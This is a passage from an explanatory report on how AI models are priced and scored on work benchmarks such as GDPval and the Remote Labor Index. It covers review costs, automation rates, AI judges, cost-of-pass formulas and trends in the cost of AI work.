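Trying the model saves money only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is 25.5 percent in this example. Below that, the buyer spends more on checking bad work than the good work saves. With OpenAI's averages of $361 for the professional and $86 for a 109-minute review, the threshold is about 24 percent. The next table shows how many times cheaper each OpenAI model made the work under three assumptions. A figure below 1 means using the model cost more than doing everything by hand.

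| Model | Win rate | Model's price alone | One try, then redo by hand | As many tries as needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o had by far the largest naive saving and was the only model that lost money. GPT-5's saving in time also shrank, from 90-fold to 1.12-fold with one try. Most of the reduction comes from redoing failed tasks, which at GPT-5's win rate adds about $220 to the cost of an average task, compared with $86 for review. But review would limit the saving even from a much better model. In the $400 example, a model that won every time would cost $102 including review, so the saving could not go much above fourfold unless review became cheaper.

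The last column uses a formula for up to n tries, in which the person reviews each attempt and does the task by hand if all n fail:

Cₙ = (M + R) × (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H.

In the example, two tries cost $253 on average, and as n grows, the cost approaches (M + R)/w, or $204. Both figures depend on the assumption that a model is as likely to succeed after a failure as on its first attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues consider that too pessimistic, because a professional would improve the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

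It can also be too optimistic. GPT-5 always succeeded on some of METR's tasks and always failed on others of the same length. In the extreme case, the model can always do half of the tasks and can never do the other half. A second try then costs $102 on each task it can't do, without completing any of them, so the average cost per task rises from $302 to $353. A buyer would do better to learn which tasks the model fails and stop giving it those.

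The formulas also omit the cost of catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses, which can be far more than the cost of the task, so the model looks cheaper than it is. They omit the cost of having a supervisor review the professional's work, which often happens in practice, so the professional looks cheaper too. Median wages understate the pay of people with 14 years' experience, but this hardly affects the ratios, because the same wages determine the cost of both the review and the work.

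### Freelance projects and a client's standard

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought finished work instead of asking experts to write tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and paid them about $41 per sample of past work. They selected 240 projects from an initial 550 and about 40 from other sources. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the hours and price the professional reported. One project requires a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another requires an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments.

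The average Remote Labor Index project took 29 hours and cost $633, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200. The average project took about four times as long as the average GDPval task but cost less than twice as much. Its cost per hour was about $22, compared with about $54 in GDPval's cost estimates.

The selection favours visual and audio work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed physical labour, conversation with the client or a long wait for results, as with search-engine optimisation. They also excluded work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories.

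Three trained evaluators then compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority. The AI passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

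The evaluators spent 11.4 minutes on average and agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance, because almost all the work fails. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3 percent of the work would agree about 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work gets more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

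At launch the best agent was Manus, a commercial product, which completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six had a combined price of $1,720, which is 1.2 percent of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Evaluators marked 46 percent of all AI results as poor quality and 36 percent as incomplete. One agent delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, and in some architectural projects the house looked different from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and web graphics for displaying data.

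Mazeika and colleagues also calculate "autoflation", the percentage fall in the total price of a set of projects if the buyer always uses the cheapest method that works. If an AI can do a $200 project for $20 but can't do an $800 project, the automation rate is 50 percent, while the total price falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18 percent. Unlike GDPval's formulas, this calculation leaves out the cost of review and of the AI's failed attempt at the $800 project. It therefore applies to a buyer who knows in advance which projects the AI can do.

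### From six projects to 99

The best automation rate rose slowly until early 2026 and then very fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July, reported a rate of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The most recent figures are from the leaderboard of 10 November, reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen.

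| Results from | Model | Automation rate | Projects completed | Maximum spending per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | $30 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 | $50 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | $150 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | – |
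| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | – |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | – |

The test setup changed along with the models. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, lists a spending limit of $30 per project at launch. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour and little relevant software. By July an agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs for 3D design, video, music and documents. The Center for AI Safety had also switched to Claude Code and Codex, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, and added a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out.

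Nobody can say how much of the rise from 4.2 to 15.8 percent came from these changes without running an older model in the new set-up. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence of progress in the models, since both had the new tools. Fable 5 had three times the budget, but the Center for AI Safety says that Fable 5's tokens cost more and that both budgets were set high enough for most projects to finish. Even so, $150 is three-quarters of the median price of a project, so the automation rate alone doesn't show that Fable 5 was the cheaper choice.

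Chance is a smaller problem for the top results. If we treat the 240 projects as a random sample, the 95 percent interval is about 11 to 20 percent for Fable 5 and 35 to 47 percent for Fable 5.2. But differences of a point or two mean little, because each project is worth 0.4 points, and Opus 5.5 and Astra were only one project apart.

Welingelichte Kringen quotes the Center for AI Safety's claim that the score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. It also points out that this pace can't last, since the score can't exceed 100 percent. One more doubling would bring it to 83 percent. The article mentions a budget for each project but doesn't say how large it is, so another change in test conditions could explain part of the jump since July.

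### Why one score was 74 percent and the other 4

Different models held the top scores on the two benchmarks in February 2026, but this explains very little of the gap between those scores. GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval at its highest reasoning effort and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index at medium effort. Brand and Burnham compare the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor built from work in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law.

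| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Written by experts | Written by experts, then made harder for AI | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Text answers | Design, 3D models, video, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Relevant ones only | Relevant and irrelevant ones | Relevant ones only |
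| Scoring | Experts compare | An AI applies a checklist | Evaluators compare |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The kind of output probably matters most. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of work with images, sound and 3D shapes, which models handled much worse than text. The early harnesses made this worse. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so the agents had to use free alternatives, and one of the two harnesses encouraged models to make videos with a separate Google model that often garbled written words.

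Where the tasks came from may also have contributed. A freelance project includes whatever the client wanted, while an expert writing a benchmark task has to describe it clearly enough for a stranger to complete and grade, which tends to remove the awkward parts. But freelancers also had to supply complete briefs, and reviewers asked for anything missing, so the two kinds of task differ less than the labels "real" and "invented" suggest.

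Task length explains less of the difference in scores between these benchmarks than it seems to. GDPval's win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, but on the Remote Labor Index, long projects have been no harder for AI than short ones. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three, yet the best score on it was less than half the best score on GDPval.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply only the files the worker needs, so messy files can't explain the gap between their scores. Messy files may help to explain the low scores on APEX-Agents, where an agent has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished work and other clients' papers. APEX-Agents also used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham suspect that the harness, which gave the model 79 tools to manage, lowered the scores.

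The scoring rules are similar enough that they shouldn't matter much. GDPval's is arguably stricter about near misses, because a grader can mark the AI's document as a loss for being slightly worse, even when a client would happily have used it. GDPval has a different weakness, because more than half of its tasks rely on live web research and about 5 percent assume a date that has since passed. One task asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

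### Why people still do the judging

Comparing finished projects by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. This agent opens both sets of files in the appropriate programs, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the judge's threshold until its average acceptance rate for four earlier agents was about 3 percent, close to the human evaluators' 3.3 percent. They then used the judge on two models that had not been used to set the threshold.

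| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help track which model is ahead. But it was not a reliable measure of how much work a client would accept. In July, a forecaster relying on it would have thought that models at the level of Opus 4.8 could already do almost a fifth of the projects, when the true share was a twelfth.

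The Center for AI Safety attributes the error to the difficulty of judging the work. To find faults in a 3D model, the judge has to operate design software, which is one of the things AI agents do worst. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A human evaluator who opened the 3D file could see this immediately.

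The new harness may have made the problem worse. The July agents, unlike the earlier ones, revised their work until an AI critic approved it. The remaining faults would therefore tend to be ones that an AI critic misses, and an AI judge would probably miss many of them too. If that is the cause, adjusting the threshold again would help only until developers improved their critics. The experiment included only two new models, too few to distinguish this explanation from the first.

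OpenAI also has an automated grader for GDPval. It agrees with human experts 66 percent of the time, only 5 percentage points less than experts agree with each other. But if a grader's errors mostly favour the same side, the overall score can be far off even when the gap in agreement is small. OpenAI's grader is based on GPT-5 and agrees less with people about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour their own answers, and they don't regard the grader as a full substitute for experts.

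The same caution applies to GDPval-AA, a version run by the company Artificial Analysis, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro compares different models' answers on the public tasks. It leaves out the professionals' work, so it can rank models but can't score them against people.

### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon depends on AI failing more often on tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety checked whether this held on the Remote Labor Index by grouping projects by how many hours they took freelancers. For the three models it tested in July, the success rate was flat or slightly higher for longer projects. METR's type of curve fitted the results poorly, so the researchers decided to keep reporting the automation rate instead of a horizon.

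They attribute the result to the models' uneven abilities. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music or test a real-time game by playing it, which a skilled person can do quickly. But they could finish some digital art or programming work in minutes that would have taken a person hours.

Such a mixture can hide the effect of length within each kind of work. Suppose an AI succeeds on 40 percent of short writing projects and 20 percent of long ones, and on 10 percent of short drawing projects and 5 percent of long ones. If four-fifths of the short projects are drawing and four-fifths of the long ones are writing, it succeeds on 16 percent of all short projects and 17 percent of all long ones. The overall rate barely changes with length, even though the rate for each kind of work halves. This could be why success falls with length on METR's software tasks and on GDPval but not here.

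The flat line also rests on few successes. GPT-5.5 completed 15 projects, and dividing them into five groups by length leaves about three in each, so one more success would raise a group's success rate by about a third. The 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed would allow a much firmer test. Still, the result is enough to show that a project's length is a poor guide to whether AI can do it unless one also knows what kind of project it is.

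### From tasks to jobs

The scores of 74 percent on GDPval and 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index don't measure the share of office or remote work that AI can do, partly because each benchmark covers only some of that work. OpenAI included occupations in GDPval if at least 60 percent of their work was digital. For an occupation at that minimum, a model that matched professionals on 74 percent of the digital tasks would match them on about 44 percent of the job, even if the benchmark sampled those tasks perfectly. The 220 published GDPval tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks that the Department of Labor lists for these occupations, or 14 percent.

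Both benchmarks also start after someone has done part of the work. A GDPval request specifies what to produce, where to find the data and often how to go about it. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much such guidance helps by cutting it from the prompts, which reduced them to 42 percent of their original length. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The full GDPval benchmark also leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or communication with other people.

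Writing a complete brief costs money that the formulas don't count. An employee who already knows the business may need only a sentence of instruction. In the $400 example, a professional who takes seven hours earns about $57 an hour. At that rate, if the model needs an extra hour of explanation, the cost of trying the model once rises from $302 to $359. With two extra hours it rises to $416, which is more than the task costs by hand.

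A worker can also ask questions and respond to criticism, while the AI in these tests gets one request and hands in one result. The complete brief makes the tests easier, because the AI doesn't have to find out what the client really wants. But the AI also gets no feedback, which makes them harder. A client who received eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes would complain, and the AI might then fix it. The automation rate could therefore understate what an AI can do with a little supervision, while it overstates how much of a freelancer's whole job the AI can take over.

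Most jobs consist of tasks that depend on one another. If a model did each task acceptably 74 percent of the time and one failure spoiled the rest, it would complete five tasks in a row only 22 percent of the time. A person who checked each task could prevent most of the damage but would still be doing part of the job. Brand and Burnham expect that if models reach top scores on the three benchmarks, people will spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, much as programmers have begun to do with coding agents.

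For freelancers, automating a task comes closer to automating the job, because they sell whole projects. A logo designer may lose a sale if the client can get an acceptable logo from an AI, although the benchmark leaves out finding the client and agreeing on what to make. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds shifting demand for freelance services and new combinations of skills. OpenAI has an interest in how people see these effects, but if the finding is right, a fixed set of past projects will gradually become less typical of what freelancers do.

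Mazeika and colleagues argue that a very high score would still be evidence about whether an AI could do future jobs. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the new jobs they moved into, because it had none of their general abilities. An AI that could do all current remote work would probably have many of those abilities and could learn the new jobs too. They add that this holds only if developers haven't fitted the AI too closely to the benchmark. Keeping 230 of the projects private makes such overfitting harder but doesn't prevent it, and the same is true of the private games in ARC-AGI-3.

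Trials that put AI in an employee's place are a better test of the inference. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of results from many benchmarks. One of those two was Fable 5.2, whose work human evaluators had accepted on 99 freelance projects. One research organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but they come from a workplace where the person who assigns the work also has to use the result.

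## Cost per successful task

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure how often an AI's work is good enough. A buyer also needs to know the cost per successful task, which is total spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks done to the required standard.

### The case for counting cost

A buyer needs finished work, and a developer can often get more tasks right by paying for a system to try again. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) tested how misleading this makes a score reported without its cost. It compared three agents with simple retrying on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents' developers had given them elaborate procedures for debugging code, exploring alternatives or reflecting on mistakes. Simple retrying meant asking a model again, up to five times, until its code passed the sample tests that came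 with the problem. One version, called warming, made each retry a little more random than the last.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50 percent more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. None of the papers that introduced these agents had reported cost as a main result. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would have credited reflection and planning with gains that a few retries could match.

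Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about finding good designs. This argument is stronger than the buyer's because it applies even to people who don't care about money. But the problems were easy by later standards, and the elaborate methods might still help with harder ones.

Dollars are an awkward unit for science, however. If a company halves its prices, its model does twice as much work per dollar even though the model hasn't changed. A company with large data centres may also be able to charge less than a small one for an equally good design. Kapoor and colleagues therefore accept that researchers comparing designs may prefer to control for computing or model size. For buyers, they favour dollar costs because substitutes can mislead. The French company Mistral once advertised a model with a chart that replaced cost with the number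 of active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process each token. By that standard, an earlier Mistral model cost about the same to run as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one provider charged twice as much for the Mistral model.

Evaluators can serve both groups by publishing token counts along with dollars, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. But capability defined by cost still depends on the model, the harness and the prices on a particular date, so it is more useful for deciding what to buy than for making comparisons across ten years.

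### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turned the idea into a formula. If an attempt costs *C* on average and succeeds with probability *R*, the expected cost of one correct result is

*v* = *C* / *R*.

The formula follows from the number of attempts a buyer should expect to make. The first success comes on attempt *k* if the previous *k* − 1 attempts fail and attempt *k* succeeds, which has probability (1 − *R*)^(*k*−1) × *R*. Averaging *k* over these probabilities gives 1/*R*, so a model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average. The table compares two hypothetical models, with and without a person checking each attempt at a cost of $10 in time.

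| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| Chance of success | 25% | 80% |
| Cost per success, free checking | $2.00 | $1.50 |
| Cost per success, $10 of checking per attempt | $42.00 | $14.00 |

Model B's attempts cost more than twice as much as A's, but each of its successful results costs less. Checking widens the gap because the buyer pays for an average of four checks per success with A and only 1.25 with B. Even if A's tokens were free, each checked, successful result from A would cost $40. When review is expensive, reliability matters far more than the price of tokens. GDPval's formulas are similar, except that they assume a professional eventually does the task by hand.

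Like those formulas, cost-of-pass assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. One attempt by A at each of 100 tasks costs $50 and produces about 25 successes, so the cost per success is about $2 whether or not that assumption holds. If A has a 25% chance of success on every attempt at every task, a buyer can get all 100 done for about $200, excluding the cost of checking. But if A can only do 25 of the tasks, retries won't complete the other 75.

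The buyer must also recognise a correct result. Suppose the checker accepts one bad result in ten. About 23 percent of the accepted work from A would then be wrong, compared with 2.4 percent from B. A would also look cheaper, at about $32 per accepted result instead of $42, because the buyer would stop retrying sooner. If each mistake cost $100 to repair, repairs would add an average of about $23 to the cost of each accepted result from A and $2.40 to each one from B.

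If checking answers costs nothing, random guessing can be the cheapest way to get correct answers on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer costs on average four times as much as a guess. Erol and colleagues had a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, answer at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It produced correct answers for about $0.0002 each, while the cheapest serious approach, which combined OpenAI's o1 with a human expert, averaged $8.07. The guesses would be worthless to a buyer, who would need an expert to find the correct ones.

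Erol and colleagues suggest several remedies, such as charging for wrong answers or requiring several successes in a row. Requiring three in a row would cut the guesser's success rate from 25 percent to 1.6 percent, while a model that was right 80 percent of the time would still pass 51 percent of the time.

The formula also helps explain why a method that raises accuracy may not be worth its price. In majority voting, a model answers a question several times and submits its most common answer. If a model answers yes-or-no questions for $1 each and is right 60 percent of the time, three independent votes raise its accuracy to 64.8 percent but triple the cost per question. Each correct answer then costs $4.63 instead of $1.67. Erol and colleagues found no saving from voting on any of their six datasets. Kapoor and colleagues had better results with retries, because the model could stop once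 an answer passed the sample tests. Voting may still be worthwhile where mistakes are very expensive, since the basic formula leaves out the cost of mistakes.

### What an attempt costs

Counting tokens is a poor way to estimate *C*, because some tokens cost much more than others. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs at list prices for the model Kimi K3. At low reasoning effort, the model's output made up 3.6 percent of the tokens but 53.6 percent of the spending. Text that the system had already processed and stored made up about 90 percent of the tokens and 27 percent of the spending. Removing half of that stored text would cut the token count by 45 percent but the bill by only 13 percent.

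Failures can also cost more than successes, because an agent that is stuck often continues until it reaches a limit. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 3 percent of rounds with a limit of 20 steps and 13 percent with a limit of 40. Even with 40, it ran out of steps in 44 percent of rounds, often after rereading files or repeating commands. Each solved task cost $8.69. Claude Opus 5 rarely needed more than 20 steps, and doubling the limit raised its pass rate by less than two percentage points.

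An agent can spend more money while waiting for a result than while doing the task. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's App Store in about 45 minutes, at a cost of $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent about $975 repeatedly checking for the approval. A better harness could have avoided most of that expense, so the $1,000 total is a poor measure of the model's ability to make an app.

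The cost also depends on how people use the system. In NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, the model gets all the questions about a book at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving the model the whole novel with having it look up the relevant passages. When the questions came all at once, looking up passages cost half as much. But a reader would probably ask one question at a time, and the model would then have to process the novel again for each. Under those conditions, looking up passages cost less than a twentieth as much, with roughly the same accuracy.

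Some costs come before the first task. On HotPotQA, which requires finding several documents to answer a question, Kapoor and colleagues searched for shorter prompts that worked equally well. The new prompts cut GPT-3.5's running cost by 53 percent, and the savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks. A firm with only 100 tasks would have lost money on the search, but its cost would be negligible when spread over a million tasks.

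### The cheapest model or person for each task

A buyer can use different models for different tasks. Erol and colleagues define the frontier cost-of-pass of a task as the lowest expected cost of a correct result from any available model or from a qualified person. The next table shows this cost for three invented tasks. The small model costs $0.02 per attempt, the large one costs $0.50 per attempt, and a person charges $30 and always succeeds.

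| Task | Small model | Large model | Person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a list | 90% success, $0.02 | 99% success, $0.51 | $30 | Small model |
| Fix a spreadsheet formula | 1% success, $2.00 | 50% success, $1.00 | $30 | Large model |
| Settle a disputed invoice | 0% success, no finite cost | 1% success, $50 | $30 | Person |

The average frontier cost is about $10.34 per task, 97 percent of which is the person's fee. Making the models ten times cheaper would cut the average by more than half, but only because the large model could then settle the invoice for $5, since the price of the two tasks that AI already does has almost no effect on the average.

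Erol and colleagues applied this method to ten models from 2024 and early 2025, pairing each with a human expert. On adding two-digit numbers, o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, the average cost per problem was $2.03 with o3-mini and $15.33 with Llama. Llama cost more because it left most of the problems to the expert.

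The result therefore depends on wages. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian pay rates, small models looked slightly better, because handing their failures to a person cost less. They assumed that experts always succeed, which understates the cost of human work on very hard problems. They also left out teams of people and models working together.

In practice, the buyer rarely knows each model's chance of success on a new task. Kapoor and colleagues tested a simple solution they call escalation, which starts with a small model and moves to a more expensive one whenever the code fails a sample test. It was more accurate than a version of LDB built on GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. For the disputed invoice, though, a buyer using escalation would pay for attempts by both models before hiring the person. A buyer without perfect foresight would therefore spend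 at least as much as the frontier shows.

### OpenAI's useful intelligence per dollar

In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (17 July 2026), the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposes a similar idea as a standard for business. She calls it "Useful Intelligence per Dollar" and divides it into four questions: whether AI is completing work that matters, what each successful task costs, whether people can depend on the result, and whether each dollar produces more value as usage grows.

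Friar gives a full calculation only for the second question. A firm adds up everything it spent, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, and divides the total by the number of tasks that met its standard. For dependability, she suggests counting how many results were ready to use, how many needed correction and how many required a person to take over. Useful intelligence per dollar is therefore a checklist, since she doesn't combine the four answers into one number.

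The calculation is sound, and it includes the cost of checking, which Erol and colleagues left out of their main results. Friar argues that the lowest token price often doesn't give the lowest cost per result and that a top model may be the best value even for routine requests. This can be true, as the example of model B shows, but OpenAI sells expensive tokens, so it has an interest in customers using the calculation to reach that conclusion.

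The same post promotes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released the week before. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7 percent on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, at an estimated cost 36.2 percent lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which scored 69.9 percent. If both cost figures cover the whole test, Sol's cost per success was about 39 percent lower. The comparison counts only the price of using the models, although Friar says a business should also count its employees' time. If each attempt needed the same expensive review, the percentage difference in cost per success would nearly disappear, because the two success rates are close. A buyer can count costs and successes on its own work to avoid relying on the seller's choice of test.

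### Whether finished work is getting cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark results with price lists from April 2024 to November 2025. It estimates how the cost of running a benchmark changed over time among models with the same score, using only models that offered the best accuracy for their price. When the score is fixed, the cost per correct answer falls at the same rate as the cost of running the benchmark, so the estimates also describe cost per success.

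Prices fell by an estimated five- to tenfold a year, roughly. The central estimates were 5.3-fold for GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold for competition mathematics and 4.7-fold for the software fixes in SWE-bench Verified. The software estimate uses only 13 data points, and its 90 percent interval is wide, from an annual rise of about 47 percent to an annual 32-fold fall. Prices fell fastest for the best results. On GPQA Diamond, the annual fall was 31-fold in the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

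Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available rose three- to 18-fold a year. Both trends are possible because each year's best model does more than the previous year's, and often uses far more computing to do it. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computing falls tenfold, but a small improvement in the score requires 100 times as much computing, so the best result costs ten times as much as before. Higher scores offset little of this increase. If the best score rose from 50 percent to 100 percent while the cost of the test tripled, each correct answer would still cost 50 percent more.

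Customers should therefore expect their bills to fall rapidly if their task stays the same, but to rise if they always buy the best model. Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. When Gundlach and colleagues held cost constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers later months and a wider range of models. Zhu estimated the capability of hundreds of models from their benchmark scores. At a constant level of capability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. The price of any particular model hardly changed. Almost all of the fall came from new models that were more capable than older ones but cost about the same.

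The estimated size of the fall depends on technical choices, such as which benchmarks anchor the capability scale. Zhu found signs that developers may have trained models on six of the ten benchmarks used. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models but lowered the central estimate of the fall to 29 percent a year, with an interval that includes no fall. The main index also did not fall between January and July 2026.

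A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower price per task, because newer models may use more tokens. If the token price falls 40 percent and the number of tokens per task doubles, the task becomes 20 percent more expensive. Zhu tried to measure the price per task directly, but the data didn't show whether it rose or fell. The broadest estimate ranges from a fall of 46 percent a year to a more than fourfold rise. Zhu had token counts from only one date, in the summer of 2026, and had to apply them to every earlier month. The first version of the paper, from August, reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew in November.

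The next table gives the central estimates in the same unit. It includes Erol and colleagues' results for two sets of competition mathematics problems. The cost halved every 2.6 months on one set and every 7.1 months on the other.

| Study | What stays the same | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues | The problems, solved by the cheapest model or person | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2-fold and 24-fold falls |
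| Gundlach and colleagues | The benchmark score | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Nothing; always the best model | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3- to 18-fold rise |
| Zhu, price per token | Estimated capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold fall |
| Zhu, price per task | Estimated capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Not established |

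Zhu also cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each level, and only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier appear in Zhu's task data, so Zhu's failure to find a fall in cost is not evidence against their estimate. On balance, the evidence suggests that benchmark problems of a fixed difficulty have become much cheaper to solve. None of these studies includes the cost of human review, so the cost of finished office work has probably fallen much less.

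### More computing on each task

Part of the rise at the frontier comes from letting models work longer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this at the UK's AI Security Institute, with token budgets 10 to 1,000 times as large as usual. The tests allowed five million tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, where 64,000 is typical. Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budgets on that exam, research-level mathematics and tasks in a computer terminal, but gained less on some other benchmarks. Newer models generally gained more than older ones from the largest budgets.

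The models could also submit an answer up to 999 times. In one condition, they received feedback after each submission on whether it was correct, which gives them the free and perfect checking that the basic cost-of-pass formula assumes. In another, they received only confirmation that the system had saved their answer. Repeated submissions helped on all five benchmarks where McFadyen and colleagues studied them. Correctness feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on a set of software repairs. A buyer whose work has no automatic test should therefore expect less from a large budget than those scores suggest.

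A larger budget can raise an agent's success rate but cost more than the additional successes are worth. For example, an agent might complete 40 percent of its tasks when it spends $1 on each and 50 percent when it spends $10. Its average cost per success rises from $2.50 to $20. But the extra $9 per task produces only one more success for every ten tasks, so each additional success costs $90. A buyer who would pay $50 for a completed task should choose the smaller budget, even though the larger one averages only $20 per success.

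Extra spending sometimes doesn't improve results. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test of forecasting world events, GPT-5.5 became more accurate as its reasoning effort increased up to the "high" setting, but did not improve further at the next higher setting.

### The dispute over METR's agents

METR's time horizons have risen quickly, but they don't measure cost. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the cost of reaching those horizons was probably rising exponentially too. If the cost rose faster than the horizons, AI would become less competitive with people on the longest tasks it could do. Published horizons would then show what AI can do, but automating those tasks would become affordable only later.

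Ord used a chart, published with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, that shows how each agent's horizon grows with spending. He couldn't use METR's total spending because METR gives its agents generous budgets to make sure they have reached their best performance. He divided the cost of a task at the agent's 50 percent horizon by the number of hours a person would need for it. An agent that spends $20 to reach a two-hour horizon costs $10 an hour by this measure, however long the agent takes.

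By Ord's reading of the chart, a human engineer cost about $120 an hour. The agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical points, but much more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models might be overestimates.

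Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, replied that successful runs cost about 3 percent as much as the human labour they replace. If human labour costs $120 an hour, that is $3.60 for each hour of work replaced, which is within the range Ord found for agents at their most economical. The two sides differ more in their conclusions than in their data because their ratios include different costs.

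Ord's hourly cost covers an attempt that has a 50% chance of failing. At GPT-5's limit, a two-hour task costs $240 per attempt, or about $480 per success, which is twice the engineer's price. His most alarming figures also describe the point where more spending barely extends an agent's time horizon, and a sensible buyer would rarely spend that much.

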